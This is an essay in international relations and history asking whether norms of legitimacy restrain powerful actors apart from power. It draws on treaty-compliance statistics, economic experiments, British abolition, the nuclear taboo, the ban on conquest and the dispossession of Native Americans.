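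The timing supports this. The share of countries with restrictions fell from 70 per cent to 31 per cent, starting about four years before they signed. In those years, they already behaved much like countries that had signed. Long before that, they had also been less restrictive than countries that never signed.

Researchers can allow for measurable differences, such as reserves or growth. Von Stein was concerned with differences they can't measure, such as a finance minister's private conviction that controls are bad policy. In its simplest form, her method uses two statements.

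- A country signs if (measured reasons to sign + u) is large enough.
- A country restricts payments if (measured pressures to restrict + e) is large enough.

Here u stands for the unmeasured influences on whether a country signs the treaty, and e for the unmeasured influences on whether it restricts payments. If u and e are unrelated, the ordinary comparison of signers with non-signers is fair. If countries with a high u tend to have a low e, the unmeasured reasons that lead a country to sign also lead it to leave payments free, and the ordinary comparison wrongly attributes their effect to the treaty. Von Stein estimated the influences on payment restrictions separately for signers and non-signers, and found a correlation of −0.53 between u and e among signers. She then estimated how the average non-signer would have behaved if it had signed, with its unmeasured traits unchanged.

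After von Stein corrected for selection, signing Article VIII still made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country freed its payments. By the second year the effect was close to zero, compared with 23 points under the ordinary method. She concluded that selection accounts for between 31 and 95 per cent of the ordinary estimate, depending on how long a country has gone without restrictions. In her view, signing Article VIII is like passing a difficult entrance examination. It shows investors which countries they can trust but does not make those countries more trustworthy.

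### The reply and what survives it

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They pointed out that a treaty can both select states that are already willing to comply and hold them to their commitments when circumstances change. They also thought that good behaviour before signing might be an effect of the treaty, just as a smoker who has promised to quit on New Year's Day may cut down in December because of the promise.

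Their criticism of the statistics was more damaging. Von Stein had changed several things at once, so they changed them one at a time. When they used her method but assumed no selection on unmeasured traits, the effect of signing a year after a country's last restriction was 16.4 points. When they allowed for selection, it was 12.9. Selection therefore accounted for three or four points, and most of the drop from Simmons's figure came from technical choices, chiefly how each model handled the passing of time. They also found an error in the method. One of the variables von Stein used to predict signing applied only to countries that had already signed, so it predicted signing perfectly, and no correct estimate exists when that happens.

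They then tried matching, which pairs each treated case with the most similar untreated one. They looked at 66 countries from four years before signing to one year after. From 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not sign, they picked those with the same record of restrictions and a similar estimated chance of signing. They also compared capital controls, membership of the world trade agreement and level of democracy, to capture a government's enthusiasm for open markets. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 countries.

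| Estimate | When | Fall in probability of restrictions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | two years after last restriction | 27 |
| von Stein | first year of free payments | 13 |
| von Stein | second year of free payments | about 0 |
| Simmons and Hopkins | year of signing | 17.7 (−0.7 to 35.6) |
| Simmons and Hopkins | year after signing | 24.2 (3.9 to 43.1) |

The ranges in brackets show how uncertain the matched estimates are. An effect of 4 points would fit the last row about as well as one of 43. Matching also adjusts only for what researchers have measured, so it cannot rule out an effect of the private convictions that worried von Stein. About a third of the countries that signed had no good match, which suggests that the countries readiest to sign had no real equivalent outside the treaty.

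The original finding is also open to the charge that it depends on technical choices. Simmons and Hopkins report that if Simmons had treated time as von Stein did, her figure would have been about 12 percentage points. That is still a sizeable effect, cutting the chance of a return to restrictions from 24 per cent to 11. The exchange provides fairly secure evidence of an effect of ten points or more in the first year or so, but no good evidence that it lasts.

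Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, reran 94 statistical models from 16 studies, replacing the outcomes with ones that membership of the world trade system should barely affect. Membership still appeared to have a statistically significant effect on 34 per cent of them, when chance alone should produce about 5 per cent by the usual standard. Countries that join such bodies evidently differ from others in many ways that the usual controls miss, so a researcher who relied on those controls could credit a treaty with effects it did not have.

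A change of government helps with part of the problem, because the new ministers inherit promises they did not choose. *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren 2009) found that a shift in a government's partisan orientation, to the left or to the right, affects whether it keeps its commitments on opening capital markets. Some apparent respect for treaties may therefore be the persistence of the preferences that led to them. A promise kept after such a shift is better evidence of constraint than one kept by the party that made it.

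The treaty evidence bears on whether rules have effects, but even Simmons's highest estimate would be little help in judging whether belief in what is rightful does. A minister who complies with Article VIII because investors would otherwise leave is like the fisherman who keeps to the limit only as long as it benefits him. In the sum from the first section, the minister's motive counts as contagion.

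### Experiments with the power held fixed

Experimenters can fill the rare cells of the table because they decide who has power and can vary how legitimate it looks. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) did this by having groups of students at Brown University play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by cheating whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do. After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperating partner. The fine was large enough that a player whose partner cooperated earned more by cooperating too.

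A computer then decided at random whether to count the votes. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. So some groups had the fine because they had voted for it, and others had the same fine because the computer had picked it. In the next round, roughly 70 per cent of choices were cooperative in the groups that had voted the fine in, against roughly half in the groups that had it imposed.

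The researchers faced the same difficulty as von Stein, because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who like cooperation. But everyone voted before learning whether the vote would count, so the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way. Among those who had voted for the fine, people whose group had adopted it by vote still cooperated more.

This looks like an effect of legitimacy, but the vote also gives students information about each other. A student who learns that a majority wanted the fine has reason to expect her partner to cooperate, and if she expects that, the fine makes cooperation the profitable choice. She may therefore be cooperating out of self-interest rather than because she sees the fine as legitimate.

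Eric Dickson, Sanford Gordon and Gregory Huber (2015) varied the enforcer instead of the rule. In their experiment, "citizens" decided how much to pay into a common fund, and an "authority" could then punish one of them. The others could help or hinder the authority, which let the researchers measure its legitimacy without asking people's opinions. Some authorities received a fixed salary and others kept the penalties they collected. The researchers also varied how much citizens could see of the authority's decisions. When citizens could see more, they were more willing to help a salaried authority than one who kept the penalties, even after the researchers accounted for what the citizens themselves stood to gain. When they could see less, support for the salaried authority fell, while support for the one who kept the penalties did not change much.

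The two authorities started with the same power to punish, but the citizens' help then made one more effective than the other. Reus-Smit thought legitimacy adds to power in this way. The result suggests that officials who live off what they confiscate will meet more obstruction than officials on a salary, at least where people can watch them.

### When the other player cannot respond

Both experiments concern people who live under an authority, but the more important case here is the person who holds power. In a dictator game between strangers who will not meet again, the dictator can take what he likes without worrying about dependence, resistance or contagion.

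Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren (2002) tested whether it matters how the dictator got the money. In one version, the experimenters gave dictators $10 or $40 to divide. In another, dictators first earned the $10 or $40 by answering questions from a business-school entrance test. Fewer than one in five dictators kept all the money when it was a gift, compared with between 70 and 80 per cent when they had earned it. In a further version, not even the experimenters could tell what a particular dictator had done, and more than nine in ten kept everything.

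Robert Oxoby and John Spraggon (2008) added the case closest to property. They ran one version in which the dictator had earned the money, one in which the receiver had, and one in which the experimenters provided it. Dictators who had earned the money kept nearly all of it. Those dividing the experimenters' money gave away about a fifth on average. Those dividing money the receiver had earned left him far more, often at least half.

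The dictator had the same power and the same possible gain in all three versions. Only the history of the money differed, and it strongly affected how much he took. This is the closest thing available to a comparison of the two cells in the bottom row of the table, and it contradicts the blunt form of the epiphenomenal thesis. The protection was incomplete, though, because many dictators still took a share of what the receiver had earned.

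John List (2007) brought the dictator game closer to robbery by letting dictators take money the other player already held. When neither player had worked for the money, many dictators took some. When both had worked for it, most neither gave nor took. The belief that people should keep what they have earned thus protected the weaker player from theft, but it also relieved the stronger one of any duty to be generous.

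These results are a poor guide to how rulers behave. A player in the dictator role who leaves a stranger $20 has shown that his scruples are worth at least $20 to him, but not what he would do with $20 million at stake. Raising the stakes from $10 to $40 changed little in Cherry and colleagues' experiment, but governments are tempted by far larger sums. Most of the participants were students, and they knew that an experimenter would see the data. Cherry and colleagues' last version shows how much that knowledge can matter.

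Another limit is that the participants learned their scruples in countries with police and courts, where other people objected when they took things. They brought those habits into a room where nobody could stop them for an hour. The experiments therefore show that a norm can affect behaviour when the power behind it is briefly absent, but not whether the norm would survive if that power never came back.

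### Evidence that would separate the claims

Compliance would be evidence that a norm has an independent effect if the party complying knew beforehand that it would lose something large, if nobody could punish it for refusing, and if the people who benefited had nothing to offer in return. A few states have arguably met these conditions. Records of the losses a government expected also help, because its compliance is better evidence if it accepted the loss than if it miscalculated.

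Evidence of persistence requires cases where a norm's supporters lose their power and the norm remains for a time. The table below continues the invented figures, starting with rulers who have both the norm and a protector to fear. The protector disappears permanently in year 0.

| Percentage of rulers who spare the land | Before | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm has no effect of its own | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
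| Norm has an effect that wears off | 90 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Norm has an effect that lasts | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An observer who looks only in the first year can reject the top row but can't choose between the other two. That choice takes decades, during which much else changes. Whatever removes the protector may also damage the norm directly. The French victories that left the German church states defenceless also broke the empire whose law had forbidden seizing them, so their seizure in 1803 doesn't show whether the loss of protection or the loss of the law mattered more.

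The most informative cases are those in which something unrelated to anyone's beliefs, such as a new machine or a change in prices, takes away the weaker side's power while the same people remain in charge. The arrival of combine harvesters in Sedaka comes close, but James Scott left the village in 1980, too soon to see whether the large farmers' old duties would disappear or settle at a lower level.

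## Norms that cost powerful states something

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the clearest case of a powerful state giving up a great deal for a norm. Constructivists also cite the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 and the decline of conquest, but how much powerful states gave up in those cases is less clear.

### The Atlantic slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned British subjects from the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the enslaved people in the West Indian colonies. Until 1867 British governments also bribed, pressed and sometimes attacked other countries to make them stop importing slaves.

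In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly to disease, and an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Norway, the most generous foreign aid donor in their comparison, gave about 1 per cent.

Britain spent only a small part of that 1.78 per cent, with 0.05 per cent of national income going to patrols, diplomacy and courts and 0.09 per cent to compensation for slave owners. Nearly all the rest is income that Britain might have earned by continuing to trade in slaves and supply plantations, together with the higher price of sugar at home. These figures depend on guesses about what would otherwise have happened. The separate items also add up to 1.95 per cent, and they match the stated total only if the item for reduced exports to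 West Africa, which may overlap with another, is left out. The loss was still plainly large, since Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent by 1850.

Kaufmann and Pape found little evidence that the patrols were a pretext for controlling the seas, the kind of hidden gain a realist would look for. French and American observers suspected this at the time, but Britain's new bases in West Africa lay thousands of miles from its valuable sea routes. Denying slaves to foreign planters would not have helped most Britons either, because it raised the price of tropical goods. Many supporters also knew that abolition would hurt their own interests. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

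In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that West Indian slavery was already in decline and that abolition suited Britain's rising industrialists. This explanation does not require a hidden plan. If it is right, Britain gave up a failing business, and its moral language followed its economic interests, much as Marx would have expected.

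The American historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the business was thriving when Parliament attacked it. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07, the period in which abolition passed. Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's claim of decline as discredited. Some later historians, including David Ryden, defend part of it, pointing to a sugar glut just before 1807 that gave planters less reason to want more slaves. The glut may help explain the timing of the 1807 vote, but it can't explain sixty years of patrols. Williams is more convincing on the origin of the movement, since industrial growth produced much of the urban middle class that ran it.

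Kaufmann and Pape trace the pressure mainly to the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists and Baptists. Dissenters saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system, and many believed that God would punish England for slavery, which made a loss of trade seem unimportant.

Only about 6 per cent of English adults belonged to the three largest Dissenting churches by the mid-1830s. But after the 1832 electoral reform, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters, and the two main parties were never more than 16 points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857. A government that offended Dissenters could lose office. In 1841 Lord Melbourne's government proposed to end the duties that kept out foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves, and fell after 33 of its own MPs deserted it.

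This explanation fits 1807 less well, because few Dissenters had any political power then. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the aristocratic parties wanted to look responsive after petitions against the slave trade gathered some 390,000 signatures in 1791–92, and that abolition threatened them less than widening the vote would have. Their argument resembles E. P. Thompson's explanation of why eighteenth-century rulers accepted legal limits.

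Britain's campaign against the slave trade shows beliefs moving a state against its material interests, but it is awkward for constructivists too. Finnemore and Sikkink's account of how norms spread gives a large role to campaigners who work across borders, but British abolitionists owed little to foreign allies, and their association with revolutionary France set them back more than ten years. Other countries did not follow Britain's example for decades. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), British patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but had only a modest effect on the trade until Brazil outlawed it in 1850.

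Britain also heeded the objections of strong states and overrode those of weaker ones. International law largely protected merchant ships from search by foreign navies in peacetime, so slavers escaped by changing flags. Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without a treaty in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845, and in 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. But Britain backed down in 1841 and again in 1858, when the United States protested about interference with ships under its flag.

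What Britain gave up is good evidence that a norm can change what a state does. It is weaker evidence that norms restrain rulers directly, because many ministers were responding to voters who could remove them. A government that didn't need votes could have ignored the Dissenters. In the sum from the first section, a voter's conscience is part of the resistance a minister faces.

In the 1833 settlement, Parliament paid slave owners £20 million and paid the enslaved nothing, although most abolitionists thought that nobody could rightfully own a person. By then the West Indian planters had no more than 19 firm supporters in the House of Commons. They got their money largely because Parliament was full of property owners who did not want to set a precedent for taking property without payment.

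### Nuclear weapons

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use them against each other, but it explains less well why the United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, against enemies that had no nuclear weapons of their own.

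In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a norm against using nuclear weapons had developed after 1945. She compared American decisions about Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945, officials had mostly assumed they would use the bomb. By March 1953, according to the minutes of one meeting, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that "the tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was already constraining them. By 1991, in Tannenwald's account, officials hardly treated nuclear weapons as an option.

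Realists answer that nuclear weapons were not much use in these wars. In 1967 a group of physicists advising the Pentagon concluded that small nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained such weapons. Colin Powell, the senior American general in 1991, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi forces. He wrote in his memoirs that it would have taken many weapons to badly damage a single armoured division in the desert, that the results unnerved him, and that he had the study destroyed. He seems to have found the option both impractical and disturbing, so his reaction supports both sides.

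An experiment can separate these reasons by presenting a case in which nuclear weapons would be useful. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to consider a conventional or nuclear strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory, and varied each option's chance of success. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), which discussed the experiment before the article appeared, reported that a small majority backed the nuclear strike when it had a 90 per cent chance of success and the conventional strike had a 70 per cent chance. Support rose further when the gap was wider. Most of those who still preferred conventional weapons were worried about setting a dangerous precedent, rather than morally opposed to nuclear use. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judges their use mostly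 by its military usefulness.

Sagan and Valentino went further in 2017 with a scenario modelled on President Truman's choice in 1945. According to Washington Monthly, participants read a mock news report about a war with Iran. The president could send troops to Tehran and lose about 20,000 of them, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. A majority approved of the bombing, even when it would kill 100,000 civilians or more.

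Later studies have mostly confirmed that support for a nuclear attack is easy to get when the target cannot retaliate. Schwartz (2024) cites a 1950 American strategy document predicting that foreigners would condemn a nuclear attack more than Americans would. He tested a related idea in the United States and India by varying which country used the weapon. Support ranged from 37 to 54 per cent and was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack than when the participants' own government did. Schwartz pointed out in Lawfare that none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons.

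People's answers also depend on what the researchers tell them. Koch and Wells found that vivid descriptions of nuclear weapons' effects and an explicit risk of retaliation each lowered Americans' support for using them, according to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022). *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of experiments, begun in 2019, with versions of the Iran scenario. It found no general human attitude to nuclear weapons, and it warns against assuming that leaders would avoid using them in a deep crisis.

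Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine do not seem to have made the public much more willing to see nuclear weapons used. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russian opinion on using them against NATO countries stayed broadly stable after the invasion, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*. In the United States, Charli Carpenter said the first results of her survey pointed to a stronger public wish to avoid nuclear use, UMass Amherst reported.

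Critics doubt that such experiments measure a taboo. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that the scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes. The respondents are also mostly members of the public, while Tannenwald's best evidence concerns officials.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes a survey experiment with British parliamentarians and American and British government employees. Officials who learned that the public supported a nuclear strike on a country without nuclear weapons were significantly more willing to endorse one. At least some of their restraint therefore depends on what they think voters will accept, and the other surveys suggest that voters would accept a lot.

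The public's aversion to nuclear use looks real but easy to overcome. There is better evidence for a stronger taboo among officials, though officials also doubted whether the weapons would work. Probably no president since 1945 has faced a war in which a nuclear strike looked both clearly useful and safe, so decades of non-use can't show how much a president would sacrifice to respect the norm.

Newer warheads may provide a harder test of the norm against nuclear use. *Nuclear Shibboleths* points out that small, accurate nuclear warheads would kill fewer civilians than older ones. If leaders hold back because of civilian deaths, these warheads should make them more willing to strike, but should make little difference if leaders think using any nuclear weapon is wrong.

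### The ban on conquest

Hathaway and Patrick (2025) write in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* that war was a lawful way to settle disputes for hundreds of years. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 outlawed war as an instrument of policy, and the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbade states to use force against one another's territory.

In 2001 the political scientist Mark Zacher argued that states had come to accept a norm of territorial integrity, which he defined as "the proscription that force should not be used to alter interstate boundaries". He reported that about 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 had changed who held the land, against about 30 per cent afterwards, and that successful conquest had nearly ceased by the late 1970s. He attributed this change partly to conscience and partly to Western governments' fear that quarrels over land would start another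 great war.

Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used a fuller list that included small seizures. He agreed that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, finding four between 1945 and his study, by North Korea in 1950, North Vietnam and Indonesia in 1975, and Iraq in 1990. But he found that attempts to take part of a state were far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war over it. Altman has since extended the argument in a book, *Taking Territory*, summarised in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

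This is evidence against Zacher's account, because the norm he describes forbids taking a reef as much as taking a province. If belief in the norm were the main restraint, small seizures should have declined too. Large seizures declined most, which suggests that states chiefly feared the wars such seizures would cause. The small seizures don't seem to be motivated by the land either. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee 2022) traces many of them to officers who wanted to advance their careers.

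Zacher's supporters can point out that the United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq and overthrew their governments but left their borders unchanged, as the political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022). A realist would say that annexing Iraq would have been expensive and pointless. The norm may still have affected how the United States used its strength, which is the role Weber gave ideas when he compared them to railway switchmen.

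Nineteenth-century Europeans had a narrower version of the rule against conquest. Goettlich (2025) shows in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* that European empires took no formally established colony from one another by force between 1815 and 1914, although they had often fought over colonies in the eighteenth century. They conquered much of Africa and Asia in the same period, and justified the difference by calling themselves civilised and the people they conquered barbarous. As with the English enclosures, the rule protected only recognised owners.

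### Since the invasion of Ukraine

American support for the modern rule against conquest has always been tied to American interests. Fazal notes in *The Return of Conquest?* that President Woodrow Wilson championed territorial integrity after the United States had finished its own conquests. After 1945 the United States became the rule's main sponsor, and in 1991 it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. But it enforced the rule inconsistently, tolerating seizures of territory by Israel in 1967 and Turkey in 1974.

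In February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine to take control of the whole country. When it declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions that autumn, 143 states voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn the move and five voted against. Western governments sent weapons and imposed sanctions, but they did not fight, and Russia kept most of what it had taken.

American policy changed in 2025. That February the United States voted with Russia against a resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity, which passed with 93 votes. President Trump threatened to take Greenland and the Panama Canal and proposed American ownership of Gaza. In November his government circulated a peace plan under which the United States would recognise Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as Russian in fact, though not explicitly in law. In January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela and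 captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Local authorities said the operation killed at least 80 people.

Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, treat Trump's threats as a challenge to the principle that states may not take land by force. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, calls the norm a crumbling pillar. Monica Hakimi, a professor of international law, told Columbia Law School that doubts about whether the United States would defend existing borders put the ban on annexation at risk throughout the international system. An experiment in China offers some support for their worry, since participants reminded of Russia's invasion of Ukraine were more likely to call an attack on Taiwan morally justified.

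Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, is less alarmed, because most borders do not depend on the United States. He estimates that 80 per cent of neighbouring pairs of states either have never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 24 pairs, about 7 per cent, have a current dispute that has involved military force in the past twenty years. New disputes are very rare once a border has been quiet for two decades, by which time traders, police and tax offices on both sides rely on it. No settled border in Latin America was disputed again during the Second World War, when conquest was common elsewhere. African governments agreed after independence to keep their colonial borders, because most feared that any change would encourage claims on their own territory.

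These stable borders are weak evidence for a norm, because self-interest can explain most of them. But they do suggest that conquest would not become widespread if the United States stopped opposing it. Methfessel (2025), in *Territorial conflicts on the world stage*, likewise finds that the rule held up well during the Cold War, although the Security Council, which was supposed to enforce it, rarely could.

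The norm has weakened along with American support for it, but so far mainly in what the United States says and what it will do for victims. The 2022 vote and the smaller 2025 vote were on different texts, so the gap between them exaggerates the change. Other states have not begun a wave of annexations, though American policy changed less than two years ago, which is too recent to expect one. Governments that take land still claim some other justification. Vladimir Putin alleged a genocide in eastern Ukraine, though Noema's *The New Politics of Territorial Expansion* says there was no evidence of one.

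The danger is greatest for states whose neighbours already claim their land. Venezuela, for example, claims two-thirds of Guyana. Schultz cautions that American reluctance over Ukraine might not extend to Guyana, since the United States might have its own reasons to protect it. If so, Guyana's safety depends more on American interests than it would if the United States defended every border on principle.

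## What happened to property when its owners were no longer needed

Guyana can hope that a stronger state will find it useful. In the eighteenth century the Native peoples around the Great Lakes were useful to both France and Britain, which wanted their furs and their warriors. French and British officials usually dealt with them as the holders of their land. By the middle of the nineteenth century the French had gone, the British had stopped arming their old allies, the fur trade had moved west, and the United States had bought or taken nearly all of the land.

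### The Great Lakes

*The Middle Ground* (White 1991) follows the Great Lakes region from 1650 to 1815. Whites needed Indians as allies and trading partners, and for a long time "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them". The French governor at Quebec had few soldiers. The Indian villagers, many of them refugees from Iroquois attacks, wanted trade goods and someone to settle their quarrels. Since neither side could compel the other, each tried to persuade the other by appealing to what it thought the other valued. Both were often wrong about this, but their mistakes led to working customs that were neither French nor Indian.

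French law demanded a killer's death, while the peoples of the region usually let an ally make amends with presents or a captive. In 1683 the French officer Daniel Dulhut executed two Indians for the deaths of two Frenchmen, matching the numbers, and then gave presents to make up for the men he had shot. Officials newly arrived in Canada often resented the expense and tedium of this diplomacy, which suggests they kept it up because they had to.

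After the British conquered New France in 1760, General Jeffrey Amherst decided that he no longer needed to court the Indian villagers, and he cut back their customary presents, including gunpowder. He underestimated their capacity to resist, and in 1763 they captured eight British forts. London recalled Amherst, and his successors resumed the presents. The king also reserved the land west of the Appalachians for Indians, a measure that his ministers had planned before the war and hurried out because of it.

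In White's account, the accommodation ended when Indians lost the power to force whites into it. Other historians doubt that it existed in this form. Gilles Havard thinks the French dominated the region and used mediation to control it, and James Merrell found that on the Pennsylvania frontier misunderstanding led only to more mistrust. Deloria (2006), in *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, accepts White's history but notes that the idea of a middle ground presumes roughly equal power, which limits how far it applies elsewhere. The Great Lakes case therefore gives little support to the hope that shared customs will protect the weak. It is not a clean test either, because British and then American officials, who had not learned the customs, replaced the French officials who had.

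### Treaties and battles

In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why settlers sometimes bought Indian land and sometimes fought for it. According to The American Conservative's summary, they concluded that the choice depended on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to the settlers and 60 to the tribe that holds it, and that a war would cost the tribe 20.

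| | Even match | Settlers much stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers' chance of winning | 50% | 90% |
| Settlers' cost of fighting | 20 | 5 |
| What settlers expect from a war | 30 | 85 |
| Most they would pay instead | 70 | 15 |
| Least the tribe would accept | 10 | 0 |

In both columns the two sides can agree on a price, so a purchase takes place without fighting. But the most the tribe can get falls from 70 to 15. Because a weak owner also gets a contract and a payment, a sale is weak evidence that the buyer respected the seller's title. *The elasticity of force* (Wood 1992), a thesis on the same subject, concluded that the government did use its military superiority to lower the price of Indian land.

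The model does less to explain why anyone fought, since both sides do better by settling. Anderson and McChesney argued that settlers had good reason to bargain when they had to fight for land themselves or with a local militia. With a standing army they could pass the cost to taxpayers, and the army's officers won promotion in wars. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the columnist John Tierney's account of their figures, in which treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840 and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, but Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* dates the change to 1865, after the Civil War. If the later date is right, battles began to outnumber treaties some twenty years before the army could have caused it.

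Counts of treaties and battles also miss how the treaties' terms changed. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling 2014) describes a computer analysis of the wording of about 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911, which placed each one on a scale from lenient to harsh. The terms grew harsher in the 1820s, when peaceful treaties still far outnumbered battles, so the United States was already using its strength in the treaties that tribes signed.

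Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for agreements that only the Senate approved. It promised to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Spirling found little sign that the change affected the terms tribes got, and concluded that institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power. But that finding compares one legal procedure with another, so it doesn't show how tribes would have fared if the United States had never used legal procedures at all.

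### Why buy at all?

The United States mostly kept paying Indians for their land even when it could have taken it. Anderson and McChesney put the total at some $800 million by the twentieth century, according to the Independent Institute. The law professor Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, thinks payment was the cheapest way to get the land. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), one claimant's title came from Indian sellers in the 1770s, and the other claimant had bought from the federal government in 1818. The Supreme Court held that only the government could buy land from Indians. Kades argues that this kept the price down by preventing whites from bidding against one another. Settlers then weakened the sellers by spreading disease and killing the game they lived on. Kades thinks the colonists would have treated Indians more brutally, or more humanely, if doing so had cost less.

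This applies the blunt form of the epiphenomenal thesis, that legitimacy norms only reflect power, to a whole continent. The account fits the pattern well, but Kades can count almost any restraint as a saving, so it is hard to see what law would contradict it.

Stuart Banner, an American legal historian, gives more weight to what people believed. In *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) he argues that most transfers fell somewhere between a free sale and a conquest. By the middle of the eighteenth century, he writes, English colonists generally accepted that Indians owned their land, and bought it from them. After independence, state governments short of money began selling speculators rights to land that Indians still held, which would take effect once the Indians sold it. Buyers traded these rights and came to think of themselves as the owners and of the Indians as a kind of tenant.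 By 1823 Chief Justice John Marshall could describe Indians as rightful occupants who could transfer their land only to the government.

Banner's history shows how a norm can weaken without anyone attacking it. Lawyers and land dealers redefined the Indians' rights to their land, so officials could respect property as scrupulously as before, and nobody had to persuade the public that robbing Indians was acceptable. The direction of the change depended on who had power, since nobody sold future rights to Connecticut farmers' land without the farmers' consent.

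### The Cherokees

The Cherokees, who lived mainly in Georgia, Tennessee and Alabama, had adopted most of the practices that American officials called civilised. They had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and the richest of them ran plantations with enslaved workers. The United States had recognised their land as theirs in several treaties. Georgia wanted the land, and wanted it more after prospectors found gold there in 1829. The state declared its own laws in force on Cherokee land and barred Indians from testifying against whites. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president offer eastern tribes land beyond the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The act formally required the tribes' consent. Churches and women's groups in the North petitioned against the bill, which passed the House by 102 votes to 97.

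The Cherokees sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court decided that it could not hear the case because they were a "domestic dependent nation" rather than a state or a foreign nation. Georgia then arrested Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, for living among the Cherokees without a state licence, and sentenced him to four years' hard labour. Worcester could sue because he was an American citizen. Georgia refused to send a lawyer. In March 1832, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, Marshall held for the court that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

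Georgia kept Worcester in prison, and that autumn it distributed Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery. President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop it. He told a friend that the ruling was stillborn. He probably never said that Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it, since that remark first appeared in print decades later. The governor released Worcester in January 1833, when Jackson needed Georgia's support in a quarrel with South Carolina.

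The U.S. government still wanted a signed treaty. In December 1835 a small faction of Cherokees, without authority from their government, signed one at New Echota that gave up all the nation's eastern land for $5 million. The elected chief, John Ross, sent the Senate a protest that he said had the support of more than 15,000 Cherokees, nearly the whole nation. The Senate ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15, the narrowest margin that met the two-thirds requirement. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the people who had stayed and sent them west. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 died in the camps and on the road.

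Because of legal norms, the Cherokees got several years' delay and a sum of money, and came within a few votes in each house of getting more. The close votes suggest that many white Americans thought the land was Cherokee property. But those Americans lived far from it, while the people who wanted it lived nearby and voted for Jackson. As in England, the law had to look just only to the people whose support the rulers needed, and the Cherokees could not vote.

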